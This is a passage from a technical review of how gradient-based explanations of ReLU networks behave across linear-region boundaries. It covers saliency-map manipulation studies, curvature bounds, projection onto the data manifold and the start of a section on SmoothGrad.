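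In a later phase, after much longer training, region boundaries move away from the data and gather where the predicted class changes. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) calls this "region migration". The paper gives region counts for four two-dimensional slices through the input space of one such network. The two slices near the decision boundary contained about 88,000 and 123,000 regions, and the two away from it about 32,000 and 33,000.

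*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* provides some theory for this phase. Its measure, local complexity, is the average amount of boundary per unit of volume around the data when small random noise shifts every bias. It is approximately a sum over neurons, in which each neuron with an open route to the output contributes

‖∇z‖ × (the probability density that the noise brings z to zero).

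A neuron therefore contributes a lot to local complexity when its gradient is large and its sum is close to zero, the same conditions that make a margin small. Unlike the margin, which depends only on the nearest boundary, local complexity depends on all the nearby boundaries.

The paper proves that when local complexity is low, the output's gradient must also be short on average over the data, up to correction terms and a factor for how strongly the later layers amplify a signal. In a network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, the late drop in local complexity came with shorter gradients and more robustness to adversarial examples. Fewer boundaries help gradient explanations by making it more likely that a nearby input has the same formula. But a short gradient means that all the explanation's scores are close to zero, and the theorem doesn't show that they rank the features consistently from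 one region to the next.

Özkan and Hirsch counted how many neurons switch along the straight line between two held-out cases from the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, a standard set of tumor measurements. Their formula predicted the counts accurately at initialization. After training, the counts were lower between cases of the same class and higher between cases of different classes.

This redistribution is unfortunate because people often want explanations for borderline cases. An applicant whom a bank has narrowly refused is close to the decision boundary, where regions tend to be most crowded. Zhang and Wu likewise found that regions on the decision boundary between a test digit and the average image of another class were usually narrower than the regions containing the test digits. Clear cases are more likely to be in large regions with stable formulas. The counts don't show how much the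 formula changes at each crossing, but a classifier's slopes often have to change direction near a curved decision boundary, as they did for the two concentric circles.

*Expressivity Saturation* (2026) reports that small networks with one to three inputs had fewer regions after training on harder tasks, where difficulty was raised by using random labels and changing the number of samples. With two inputs, the decision boundaries also got worse as the tasks got harder. An explanation that rarely changes may therefore come from a network that has failed to learn the finer structure of its task.

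Researchers also disagree about whether boundaries near the data are undesirable. ROLL pushes them away to make gradients stable. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (2026) instead proposes a penalty that pulls them toward the data points, and proves that this increases the number of regions there. The extra regions are meant to give the network more pieces to fit the function where the data lie. This second approach makes every margin smaller, but it does not necessarily make explanations less stable over a fixed distance. In Yarotsky's approximation of x², extra pieces of this kind bring neighboring slopes closer together.

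## Images altered to change the explanation but not the prediction

Sampling random directions, as Zhang and Wu did, can miss a rare region with a very different formula, which a deliberate search is more likely to find. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, ran such searches on photographs. They altered each picture too slightly for a person to notice and tried to change its saliency map as much as possible while keeping the network's predicted label the same.

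### Random changes and optimized changes

Ghorbani and colleagues used 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, that the pretrained image classifier SqueezeNet had labeled correctly. They changed each color value by no more than a set limit, such as 2 or 8 levels out of 256. They explained each picture's score with the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference picture to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two pictures. In each map, they divided the absolute scores by their sum so that brightening or dimming the whole map did not count as a change.

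They compared maps by the rank correlation over all pixels and by how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

As a baseline, they raised or lowered every pixel by the full limit, choosing the direction at random. Even without an adversary choosing the changes, on average fewer than 30 percent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 at a limit of 8, whichever method produced the map.

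The figure is less extreme than it sounds. In a picture of the usual size, 1,000 pixels are about 2 percent of the total, so two unrelated maps would share only about 2 percent of their top 1,000 pixels. Even two gradients with a correlation of 0.7 would share only about 26 percent if their values followed a joint normal distribution. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random changes left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact. The ranking of individual pixels was unreliable, but a viewer would often have seen the same part of the picture stand out.

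These pictures are also not in neighboring regions. Changing each of about 150,000 color values by 8 levels moves a picture a distance of about 12, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The median region margin in Lee and colleagues' digit network was 0.0006. The networks differ, but a move of 12 surely crosses very many boundaries. The experiment therefore shows how explanations vary among pictures that look the same, a much larger set than the pictures just across one boundary.

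Two kinds of search produced the optimized changes. One lowered the scores of the highest-ranked pixels, and the other moved the map's center of mass as far as possible. Each search took 300 small steps and, from the pictures that still had the original label, kept the one whose map had changed most. Both reduced the overlap and the rank correlation far more than random changes did, and the maps changed significantly even at a limit of 2. In the paper's main examples, the maps of the altered pictures no longer made sense, although the network had become more confident in its label.

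Integrated gradients were the most robust to both random and optimized changes. The credit example suggests why. With a reference of (0, 0), this method gives x₁ the same score on both sides of the boundary, as DeepLIFT does, because nearly all of the line from the reference lies to the left of the boundary. An average over a long line changes little when only the end of the line crosses into another region. Altering a photograph, however, shifts almost the whole line, and the optimized changes still altered the integrated gradients maps.

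The same weakness appeared in influence functions, which estimate how much each training example, rather than each pixel, mattered for a prediction. Random changes to 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers lowered the average rank correlation between the influences before and after to 0.8. Optimized changes made the two rankings essentially uncorrelated but shifted the network's confidence by less than 5 percent on average.

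### Why the search uses softplus

Changing an explanation step by step requires calculating how the gradient responds to a small change in each pixel. This response is a second derivative, which in a ReLU network is zero even close to a boundary, as at (0.49, 1) in the credit example.

Ghorbani and colleagues therefore ran the search on a copy of the network in which softplus replaced ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz)).

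Softplus has a smooth bend where ReLU has a kink. Its slope rises from 0 to 1, mostly between z = −2/β and z = 2/β, so a larger β gives a sharper bend. With β = 10, the slope for x₁ at (0.49, 1) is 0.05 and falls at a rate of about 5 per unit of x₁. A search for an input that reverses the slope's sign can now use this rate to determine that x₁ should increase.

After the search, Ghorbani and colleagues tested the altered images on the original ReLU network and found that the changes worked there too. This makes sense because softplus spreads each gradient jump over a narrow strip around the boundary without changing its total. The second derivatives of the smooth copy therefore reflect nearby jumps in the original.

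### Reproducing a chosen map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing the new explanation map in advance. In one example, they gave a picture of a dog the map of a picture of a cat. In another, the map contained a sentence saying that it had been manipulated.

Their search reduced the distance between the picture's map and the target map plus a weighted penalty for any change in the network's output. They also used softplus during the search and ran a final test on the original ReLU network. The main experiments used the image classifier VGG-16 and six explanation methods, with 100 runs per method. Each run drew two ImageNet photographs at random, took the target map from one and altered the other.

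The six methods were the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and pattern attribution. The last three use special rules to pass scores backward through the network. For all six, the altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals, but their maps closely resembled the targets. Results for the gradient method were comparable on three other classifiers, ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and the search also succeeded for LRP on CIFAR-10 photographs.

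The predicted class never changed in the main runs. The median change in the output, measured as the length of the difference between the two lists of class probabilities, was on the order of 0.001 for every method.

Keeping the network's output nearly the same is a much stricter condition than keeping the label. Suppose a bank approves every applicant whose credit score in the small network exceeds 1. Applicants at (0.49, 1) and (0.8, 0.9) are both approved, but their scores are 1.49 and 1.1, so it is unsurprising that the scores have different explanations. Ghorbani and colleagues fixed only the label, so the network's confidence could change. In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, the probabilities of all the classes stayed nearly the same.

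The class probabilities can stay nearly the same even when the scores that go into the softmax change. Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and when a network is almost certain of its label, large changes in the scores may barely affect the probabilities. In the tests on other classifiers, Dombrowski and colleagues kept the scores themselves approximately constant, so the effect doesn't depend on score changes that are lost in the softmax.

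### Many small changes add up

Ghorbani and colleagues use the Hessian, the matrix H of the output's second derivatives, to account for how much such small alterations can change an explanation. A small change δ in the input changes the gradient by approximately Hδ. In a linear model, H is zero, so the explanation never changes.

Their simplest nonlinear example is a single smooth neuron with the output g(w·x). Relative to its own size, each slope changes by

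(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

If δ raises pixels with positive weights by ε and lowers pixels with negative weights by ε, then w·δ is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a weight vector of length 1 spread evenly over d inputs, that sum is √d, or about 388 for a photograph with 150,000 color values. Many tiny pixel changes can therefore add up to a large w·δ. CIFAR-10 pictures have only 3,072 color values, and their maps were indeed harder to change.

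But the single neuron can't explain the experiment on its own. Every slope changes by the same proportion, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same, and so does the map once its scores are divided by their sum. Ghorbani and colleagues point out a different limitation, that the direction which changes the slopes most also changes the prediction most. A network needs more than one neuron to alter the map separately from the prediction.

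For a hidden layer of neurons with activation function g, weights wⱼ and output weights vⱼ, the gradient is the sum of vⱼg′(wⱼ·x)wⱼ, and the Hessian is the sum of vⱼg″(wⱼ·x)wⱼwⱼᵀ. The gradient depends on how steep each neuron's response is, and the Hessian on how sharply it bends. A neuron close to its bend can add a lot to the Hessian but little to the gradient, so moving the input along that neuron's weight vector changes the explanation much more than the score.

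Ghorbani and colleagues checked this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a softplus version of their network that they had trained further. The direction that changed the map most was generally almost perpendicular to the direction that changed the score most. This is expected even of unrelated directions, which in 3,072 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular. It still makes the manipulation possible, because a step perpendicular to the score's gradient leaves the score unchanged to first order.

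In a ReLU network, the change in the gradient is the sum of its jumps at the activation boundaries between the original and altered images, which replaces the Hessian term Hδ. With one hidden layer, each jump is a multiple of the weights wⱼ of the neuron that switches on or off, and the Hessian formula gives the same pixel pattern for that neuron. An alteration can change the explanation map without changing the score if it crosses many boundaries where the gradient jumps add up but the effects on the score cancel.

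### Turning the gradient requires a bend

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All inputs with a given output form a surface in the input space, like a contour line on a map. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so it is perpendicular to this surface. An alteration that keeps the output constant but turns the gradient moves the image to a part of the surface that faces another way, so the surface must bend between the two points.

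In a ReLU network, the surface is flat inside each region and bends only at kinks on the boundaries. In the credit example, the contour for an output of 1.49 is a V that slopes down from (0.49, 1) to (0.5, 0.99) and back up to (0.51, 1). The two applicants are on opposite arms of the V, and the gradients there, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), are perpendicular.

Curvature measures how fast a surface turns per unit of distance, and at a kink it is infinite. With softplus it is finite, which allows Dombrowski and colleagues to prove a bound. They divide each gradient by its length, since this doesn't affect the relative importance of the pixels. For two inputs on the same surface of constant output, the difference between these normalized gradients is at most

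βC × (distance along the surface),

where C depends on the network's weights. The proof first bounds the Hessian by β times a constant. It then divides by the length of the gradient to get the surface's curvature, and finally adds up the turning along the shortest path between the two inputs.

The credit example lets us compare the bound with the actual change. With softplus in place of ReLU, the outputs at (0.49, 1) and (0.51, 1) are still exactly equal, and the sharpest curvature of the contour is β/2. The table uses β/2 instead of the looser constant from the proof.

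| β | Slopes for x₁ at 0.49 and 0.51 | Change in normalized gradient | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 and −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.46 and −0.46 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 and −1.00 | 1.41 | 13.4 |

Two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so the bound in the last row excludes nothing. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the actual change settles at 1.41, but the bound goes to infinity, so the theorem gives no finite bound on the change for a ReLU network itself.

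The bound can also be vacuous for moderate β because C may be very large. C includes the product, over all layers, of the square root of the sum of each layer's squared weights. In a random network with 200 neurons per layer and weights of variance 2/200, this square root is about 20 per layer, so ten layers contribute a factor of about ten trillion. C also grows as the gradient shrinks, and the theorem requires the gradient's length to stay above some positive minimum near the input.

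The theorem shows that an explanation can't turn quickly where the surface is nearly flat. Where the surface may be curved, a large upper bound isn't evidence that the explanation changes much; that evidence comes from the experiments. Curvature is infinite at every kink, whether the gradient turns there by 1 degree or by 90, so comparing ReLU networks requires the angles of their kinks and the distances between them.

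The account is still useful in practice because it implies that reducing β should make explanations harder to manipulate. Dombrowski and colleagues confirmed this for maps computed with a smoothed copy of the network.

### Can a map be changed into anything?

Dombrowski and colleagues write that one can change a map into an arbitrary target, and Sarpong and Commey repeat the claim in their survey. Taken literally, this is false for the gradient of any fixed ReLU network, because the network has only finitely many gradients and there are infinitely many possible maps. The credit network has only two gradients, and no applicant will receive an explanation in which x₁ has no effect.

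The matrix formula gives a stronger limit for some networks. The local weights w always end with the factor W₁, the first weight matrix, so every gradient is a combination of that matrix's rows. Lee and colleagues' digit network has 784 input pixels but only 300 first-layer neurons, so its gradients at all inputs are combinations of the same 300 patterns. Even if the network could produce every such combination, the best one would typically reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.62 with a randomly drawn target map.

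This limit does not apply to VGG-16, because its first layer has far more neurons than the picture has color values. The finite number of gradients also matters little there. A network with 150,528 inputs would need at least about 2^180,000 different gradients to have one within a cosine similarity of 0.9 of every possible direction. VGG-16 applies ReLU at about 13.6 million places, so it could in principle have up to 2^(13.6 million) activation patterns. But most of those patterns probably correspond to no picture, and a manipulation can use only regions close to the original, so counting alone cannot show whether a close match is possible.

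In the 100 runs for each method, the target was the same network's explanation of another photograph rather than an arbitrary map. The network was therefore known to produce that map for some input, and the runs show that it also produces a very similar one for an image almost identical to an unrelated photograph. This is already disturbing for anyone who uses the maps. The map with the written sentence suggests that altered images can also produce maps unlike ordinary explanations, but it is a single example.

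### Later measurements

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, repeated both kinds of search on a pretrained ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing pixel changes of 2 to 16 levels. They also found that an alteration made for one explanation method can affect others, particularly when the network's output surface is not smooth. A search against the plain gradient may therefore also succeed against integrated gradients, with much less computation than searching against integrated gradients directly.

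The problem persists in newer work, but its size varies greatly between networks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) searched for the worst small alteration of each picture in Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their sensitivity score is the difference between the normalized maps before and after the alteration, minus a penalty for changes in the network's log-probabilities. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 0.61 on average, which corresponds to turning the gradient by about 36 degrees. The standard deviation was 0.5, so some pictures were far more fragile than others. When they trained the same architecture with a larger learning rate, the average score fell to 0.10, or about 6 degrees, and accuracy rose from 77 to 83 percent.

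Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute the improvement to curvature. A larger learning rate steers training toward networks whose output responds less sharply to changes in the weights. The researchers prove, under idealized conditions that include a smooth loss, that the output then also responds less sharply to changes in the input. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, scored only 0.11 with ordinary training. Transformers contain a softmax in every attention layer, so they are not piecewise linear even when they use ReLU elsewhere.

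Mehrpanah and colleagues explain log-probabilities instead of class scores, so their scores are not directly comparable with the earlier results. Within one region of a ReLU network, the gradient of a class's log-probability is that class's weights minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' weights. The probabilities vary with the input, so this gradient changes even where the local affine map stays the same. The log-probability therefore has nonzero second derivatives, which lets them search without softplus. But those derivatives contain no information about the kinks, so the search may overlook changes just across a boundary, and 0.61 may understate the worst case.

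Searching for altered images can reveal instability but can't prove that an explanation is stable. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) tried to prove stability. They add random noise to a picture 100 times and record which pixels rank in the top K percent of the map each time. If a pixel is inside the top K percent often enough, or outside it often enough, they can guarantee with 99.9 percent confidence that no alteration of length up to 0.10 will change its place in the smoothed map. They applied this method to 12 explanation methods and five ImageNet classifiers.

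For explanations at the level of input pixels, almost no pixels were certified with the plain gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP.

A missing certificate doesn't prove that a pixel's rank is fragile under tiny changes. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.15, or about 38 gray levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1, which is enough to make a picture visibly grainy. The gradient's ranking evidently changes under such noise, but it might still stay the same under a single alteration of length 0.10. The certificates for LRP don't contradict Dombrowski and colleagues, who successfully manipulated LRP maps, because the certificates apply to a vote over 100 noisy copies and the manipulation targeted the map of one picture.

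*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that such manipulations also work on models that combine images and language. Training a network to keep its predictions stable doesn't necessarily keep its explanations stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify altered images correctly, concentrated saliency maps on fewer pixels but could make them less stable.

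### Is the altered map wrong?

All these experiments treat a changed map as a failure of the explanation. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) objects that the network may have processed the altered picture differently, and if so, a faithful explanation should change. The same label is weak evidence of the same reasoning, because a classifier reduces a long computation to one of a few classes. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) gives the same reason for why researchers don't accept such manipulations as a formal test of faithfulness.

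The objection is correct for the plain gradient of a ReLU network, because each map is the exact slope of the network at the picture it explains. It is strongest against Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment, where only the label stayed fixed. It is weaker against Dombrowski and colleagues' experiment, where the output hardly moved, but it still holds because two inputs can have equal outputs and respond differently to a further change, as the two credit applicants do.

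A stable explanation can also be useless. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) notes that a correct explanation of an unstable model has to be unstable, while an explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly stable but describes nothing. Anani and colleagues ran into this in practice when they computed gradient maps at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18 instead of at the pixels. Nearly all the scores were certifiably stable, but the maps were almost constant grid patterns that located objects no better than chance.

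*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that any explanation that tracks an unstable model must be unstable too, where an unstable model is one whose output can jump under arbitrarily small changes to the input. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, so the theorem doesn't show that every faithful explanation of a ReLU network has to be unstable. Explanations based on the slope are unstable because the slope jumps, but an explanation based on something else might not be.

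*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) takes the opposite view, that a sound method must give similar explanations for similar input-output pairs. The gradient fails this requirement for the two credit applicants. But a method that met it could not correctly show both applicants whether using slightly more credit would help.

The requirement is more reasonable when a map is supposed to show which part of a picture the network relied on. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees that a network has classified a tissue image as malignant and examines the area that the map highlights. If the map for an indistinguishable image with the same result highlights a different area, the doctor has no reason to prefer the first area to the second. Both maps still correctly show how the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, but that doesn't support the doctor's inference about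 where the evidence is.

When an explanation method does more than report the gradient, it is sometimes possible to separate the instability the method adds from the instability of the network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) considers explanations that follow a path from a reference to the input and divide each change in the output among the features, using weights that depend on the gradient. The paper separates the change in such an explanation into two parts. The first comes from the model's altered response along the path, which a faithful method should show. The second arises because the altered gradients change the weights, so the method would divide even the original output changes differently. A designer can try to reduce the second part without hiding anything about the network. The plain gradient has no second part, because all of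 its instability comes from the function it describes.

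## Gradient directions that the data do not constrain

Most small changes to a photograph produce an image that no camera would take, such as the same scene covered in faint speckle. A network's training data contain no such images, so they do little to constrain how the network's output responds to these changes. But a gradient explanation depends on the output's slope in every direction, including the unrealistic ones.

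Researchers describe the realistic changes using a data manifold, a lower-dimensional surface in the input space near which they assume real data lie. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (Tiwari and Konidaris, 2023) gives the example of painted faces. Each image consists of about three million numbers, but realistic faces vary in far fewer ways, such as the shape of the nose or the style of the painter.

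The tangent space at a point on the data manifold is the set of directions in which a tiny step stays on the manifold. A gradient splits into a part that lies in this space and a part perpendicular to it. The first part describes how the output responds to realistic changes in the input, and the second how it responds to changes that lead away from the data.

### Three functions that agree on all the data

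Suppose two thermometers hang side by side and always show the same temperature, so every pair of readings (x₁, x₂) in the data lies on the line x₂ = x₁. The functions x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ have different gradients but are equal at every data point. At (3, 3), for example, all three equal 3.

| Function | Gradient | Part along the data | Perpendicular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
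| x₂ | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| 5x₁ − 4x₂ | (5, −4) | (0.5, 0.5) | (4.5, −4.5) |

The parts along the data match because each function rises by 1 when both readings rise by 1. The perpendicular parts describe what happens when the thermometers' readings differ, which never occurs in the data. More generally, x₁ + λ(x₁ − x₂) fits the data equally well for every λ, so more data of this kind cannot determine λ.

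Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that the same freedom exists on curved manifolds. Any smooth function on a d-dimensional manifold inside a D-dimensional input space can be extended to a smooth function on the whole space, with freely chosen derivatives perpendicular to the manifold, provided that they vary smoothly from point to point. The function's values on the manifold determine its derivatives along the manifold. The proof uses local coordinates, D − d of which are zero everywhere on the manifold. Adding each of these, multiplied by the desired slope, to the function leaves its values on the manifold unchanged.

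For images, the dimension d of the data manifold is much smaller than the input dimension D, so the data leave most of the explanation unconstrained. Anders and colleagues show that, for any target explanation, some function with the same values on the data has a gradient within a mean squared error of d/D of the target. This bound requires coordinates aligned with the manifold and explanation entries scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The data still constrain part of the gradient. In the thermometer example, no function that equals x₁ on the data can have the gradient (−1, −1), because its two slopes must add up to 1.

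Models with nearly the same outputs can therefore carry very different explanations, as Anders and colleagues confirmed with trained image classifiers.

### What training leaves in place

Even if nobody chooses the perpendicular slopes, they have to come from somewhere. In the simplest case they come from the random initial weights.

Suppose gradient descent trains a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to output the temperature, where x₁ and x₂ are readings from two thermometers that always agree in the data. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of the input, so it adds the same amount to both weights and their difference never changes. Weights that start at (0.3, −0.5) end at (0.9, 0.1), while weights that start at (−0.5, 0.3) end at (0.1, 0.9). The two models make the same predictions on all the data but rank the thermometers' importance in opposite orders.

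Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If the data lie in a linear subspace and training changes only the first layer's weights, the components of those weights perpendicular to the subspace keep their initial values. When k of the m neurons are active at an input and ℓ of the d input dimensions are perpendicular to the subspace, the perpendicular part of the gradient has a length of at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with high probability. This lower bound doesn't depend on how long training lasts, and it is about 0.47 when half the neurons are active and 90 percent of the dimensions are perpendicular.

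Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones reduces this leftover part. In the linear model, a slight penalty would gradually make the two weights equal, both close to 0.5.

Real images do not lie in a flat subspace, so the part of the gradient that the data do not constrain has to be measured. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) created a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They trained a generative network to turn 10 numbers into a 1,024-pixel image of a digit, so the manifold is 10-dimensional. They then trained a classifier on the generated digits and divided the length of the gradient's component tangent to the manifold by the length of the whole gradient. For a random vector, this ratio is about √(10/1024), or 0.1.

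For a classifier with over 99 percent accuracy, the average fraction was 0.31. This is clearly above chance, but at that value the perpendicular part still has 95 percent of the gradient's length, because the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the gradient. The fraction started at the chance level, rose quickly in early training and then declined as the network fit the labels more closely. With adversarial training, it reached 0.68.

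A classifier can be accurate even if only a small fraction of its gradient lies along the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues construct a problem in which a classifier with no test errors has gradients that lie along the manifold for about half the inputs and perpendicular to it for the other half. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) measured loss gradients, which are weighted combinations of the class scores' gradients. On generated faces, they found that the loss gradients of ordinarily trained classifiers followed the manifold only slightly more than random vectors do.

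Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) prove in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that, for very small random noise, the share of the squared gradient norm perpendicular to the data manifold equals the share of the output's squared response that comes from perpendicular noise. A gradient therefore lies along the manifold exactly when small perpendicular changes to the input don't affect the output. On CIFAR-10, the outputs of networks with little or no robust training changed more under perpendicular noise than under noise along the estimated manifold. Moderate robust training reversed this with little effect on the response to noise along the manifold. Stronger robust training reduced that response too, and accuracy fell steeply.

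### Projecting the explanation

Anders and colleagues propose showing only the gradient's projection onto the tangent space. Two functions that agree everywhere on the manifold have identical projected gradients there. In the thermometer example, all three functions get the explanation (0.5, 0.5).

The projection was tested on pairs of image classifiers whose gradient maps looked completely different. The outputs in each pair had a mean squared difference of about 0.001, and the accuracies differed by about 0.2 percentage points. After projection, the two networks' maps looked much alike and were less noisy. They were also considerably harder to manipulate on purpose.

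Some of this similarity follows from the method. Anders and colleagues kept 30 dimensions for the 784-pixel pictures of digits and clothing, so every projected map for a given picture is a combination of the same 30 patterns. They also tested the maps by removing the highest-scoring pixels and tracking the network's confidence. The projected maps performed well, which is better evidence that the projection keeps something useful.

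Bordt and colleagues asked people to compare the tangent and perpendicular parts. In 600 comparisons, participants judged the tangent part more structured 580 times and never chose the perpendicular part. When they compared two explanations of the same digit, they preferred the one with the larger tangent fraction by 315 to 143. But a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, even though it is unrelated to the network. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

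Whether projecting the gradient is necessary depends on what the explanation is for. A network that computes x₁ does not use the second thermometer, yet the projected explanation gives that thermometer half the credit. This is a reasonable description of how the output varies over the data, but it is wrong about what the network computes, and the error matters if the first thermometer breaks. The plain gradient (1, 0) shows that the output depends on the first thermometer alone.

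The guarantee also requires exact agreement on the whole manifold, which real networks only approximate. Projection removes arbitrary slopes in directions away from the data from an explanation, but it does not remove rapid changes of slope along the data. For example, if the input x of the jagged function g runs along the manifold, all of g's slope reversals remain after projection.

### Finding the tangent directions

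Projecting an explanation requires the tangent space, which can only be estimated for real data. For digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each picture and its nearest neighbors in the training set. This fails for CIFAR-10, where a photograph's nearest neighbors show different objects rather than slight variations of the same one. They therefore trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture to a short code and reconstruct it, and recorded how the reconstruction changed as the code changed. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and they call the same task for ImageNet "expensive and challenging".

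Even the number of dimensions is uncertain. Anders and colleagues used 30 for handwritten digits, while Bordt and colleagues generated their digits from 10. Melamed and colleagues found that a single flat subspace needs 86 dimensions to capture 90 percent of the variance in the digits and 153 to capture 95 percent. These numbers measure somewhat different things, since a curved surface with few dimensions can span a flat subspace with many more. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) notes that approximating a curved manifold as flat can make perpendicular directions appear tangent.

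The more dimensions the estimated manifold has, the less of the gradient the projection removes. Bordt and colleagues point out that the best image generators need codes almost as long as the image itself, and if the estimated manifold fills the input space, every gradient lies entirely along it. For their more realistic datasets, they used an autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original images. Tiwari and Konidaris conclude that estimating the geometry of image manifolds "remains largely unsolved".

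Later methods have the same requirement. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes two variants of integrated gradients that use the manifold. One replaces the straight line from the reference to the input with the shortest path on the manifold, and the other chooses the reference so that the explanation lies in the tangent space.

### Which jumps matter for real inputs

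A gradient jump can be split in the same way. The following is an inference from the rule that a jump is perpendicular to its boundary, not a finding of these studies.

The function x₁ − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.01), again with data on the line x₂ = x₁, has a boundary parallel to the data and a short distance away. The gradient is (1, 0) at (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 2) at (0.51, 0.49), so the sign for x₁ reverses. But the jump (−2, 2) is perpendicular to the data, and both gradients have the same tangent part, (0.5, 0.5). They therefore predict the same change in output for any change that keeps x₁ and x₂ equal. No real input lies beyond the boundary, and the two gradients do not disagree about changes from one real input to another.

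In the credit network, the boundary is x₁ = 0.5 and the gradient jumps by (−2, 0) there. If x₂ = x₁ for every applicant, the jump splits into (−1, −1) along the data and (−1, 1) perpendicular to them. As both features increase together, a real applicant's score rises by 2 per unit until they reach 0.5, then stops rising. Here the two formulas give different slopes for a change that real applicants can make, and projection correctly keeps this difference, with the explanation going from (1, 1) to (0, 0).

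Most gradient jumps in a trained network probably have one part along the data manifold and one part perpendicular to it. If a neuron's input gradient were unrelated to the manifold of Bordt and colleagues' digits, only about a tenth of the jump's length would lie along the manifold. The region boundary would also typically be about ten times as far away along a realistic change to the input as along the shortest path. Region margins measure the shortest path, so they may greatly overstate how often realistic changes move an input into a region with a different linear formula.

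Tiwari and Konidaris provide some evidence for this. Their upper bound on the density of boundaries on a manifold depends on how much the neurons' gradients shrink when projected onto the tangent space. They also trained a network on painted faces and connected generated faces in two ways, with a curve through 100 other generated faces and with a straight line through the input space. The curve crossed significantly fewer regions per unit of length. However, they trained the network on random labels and did not measure the jumps.

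One could measure how often each kind of jump occurs by following paths between similar real inputs, computing the gradient on both sides of every boundary, and projecting the difference onto the tangent space. Comparing the projected jump with the projected gradient would show whether the network's response to realistic changes in the input shifts slightly or reverses.

The closest existing measurement is by LeJeune, Balestriero and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation*. They took small steps tangent to the manifold and measured the squared change in the network's gradient. For a residual network on CIFAR-10 test images, this measure fell from 0.50 to 0.12 when training included shifted and mirrored copies of the training images. The gradients did not get shorter, so they had become more stable. But the measure counts the whole change in the gradient,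 including any part perpendicular to the manifold.

*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* presents an algorithm that finds nearly every region boundary along a line, even in residual networks. The paper applies it to 1,024 closed paths, each connecting a CIFAR photograph to copies shifted by a few pixels. In residual networks large enough to fit all their training labels, extra width added regions to these paths but brought the output closer to a straight line between the copies. That result depends only on slopes along the path, so in very large networks the jumps in slope along the data may be smaller or cancel more completely.

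Shifting an image horizontally and vertically also gives two tangent directions without an autoencoder, because a slightly shifted photograph is still realistic. Projecting the gradient jumps onto those two directions would be an easy first test, but testing the other tangent directions would still require an estimate of the manifold.

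## Smoothing the explanation and what it costs

Projecting a gradient onto the data manifold does not remove jumps that point along the manifold. Smoothing shrinks those jumps too, because it replaces the formula at one input with an average of the formulas around it. The explanation then changes gradually as an input crosses a region boundary.

### Averaging over noisy copies

The best-known smoothing method, SmoothGrad, came from an observation about a single pixel. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, altered a photograph by so little that the first and last versions looked the same, and plotted one pixel's derivatives along the way. The derivatives swung widely. They suggested that the graininess of saliency maps might come from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the slopes, though they allowed that it might also be a faithful picture of the network. SmoothGrad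 adds normally distributed noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

(1/n) · [∇f(x + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ)].

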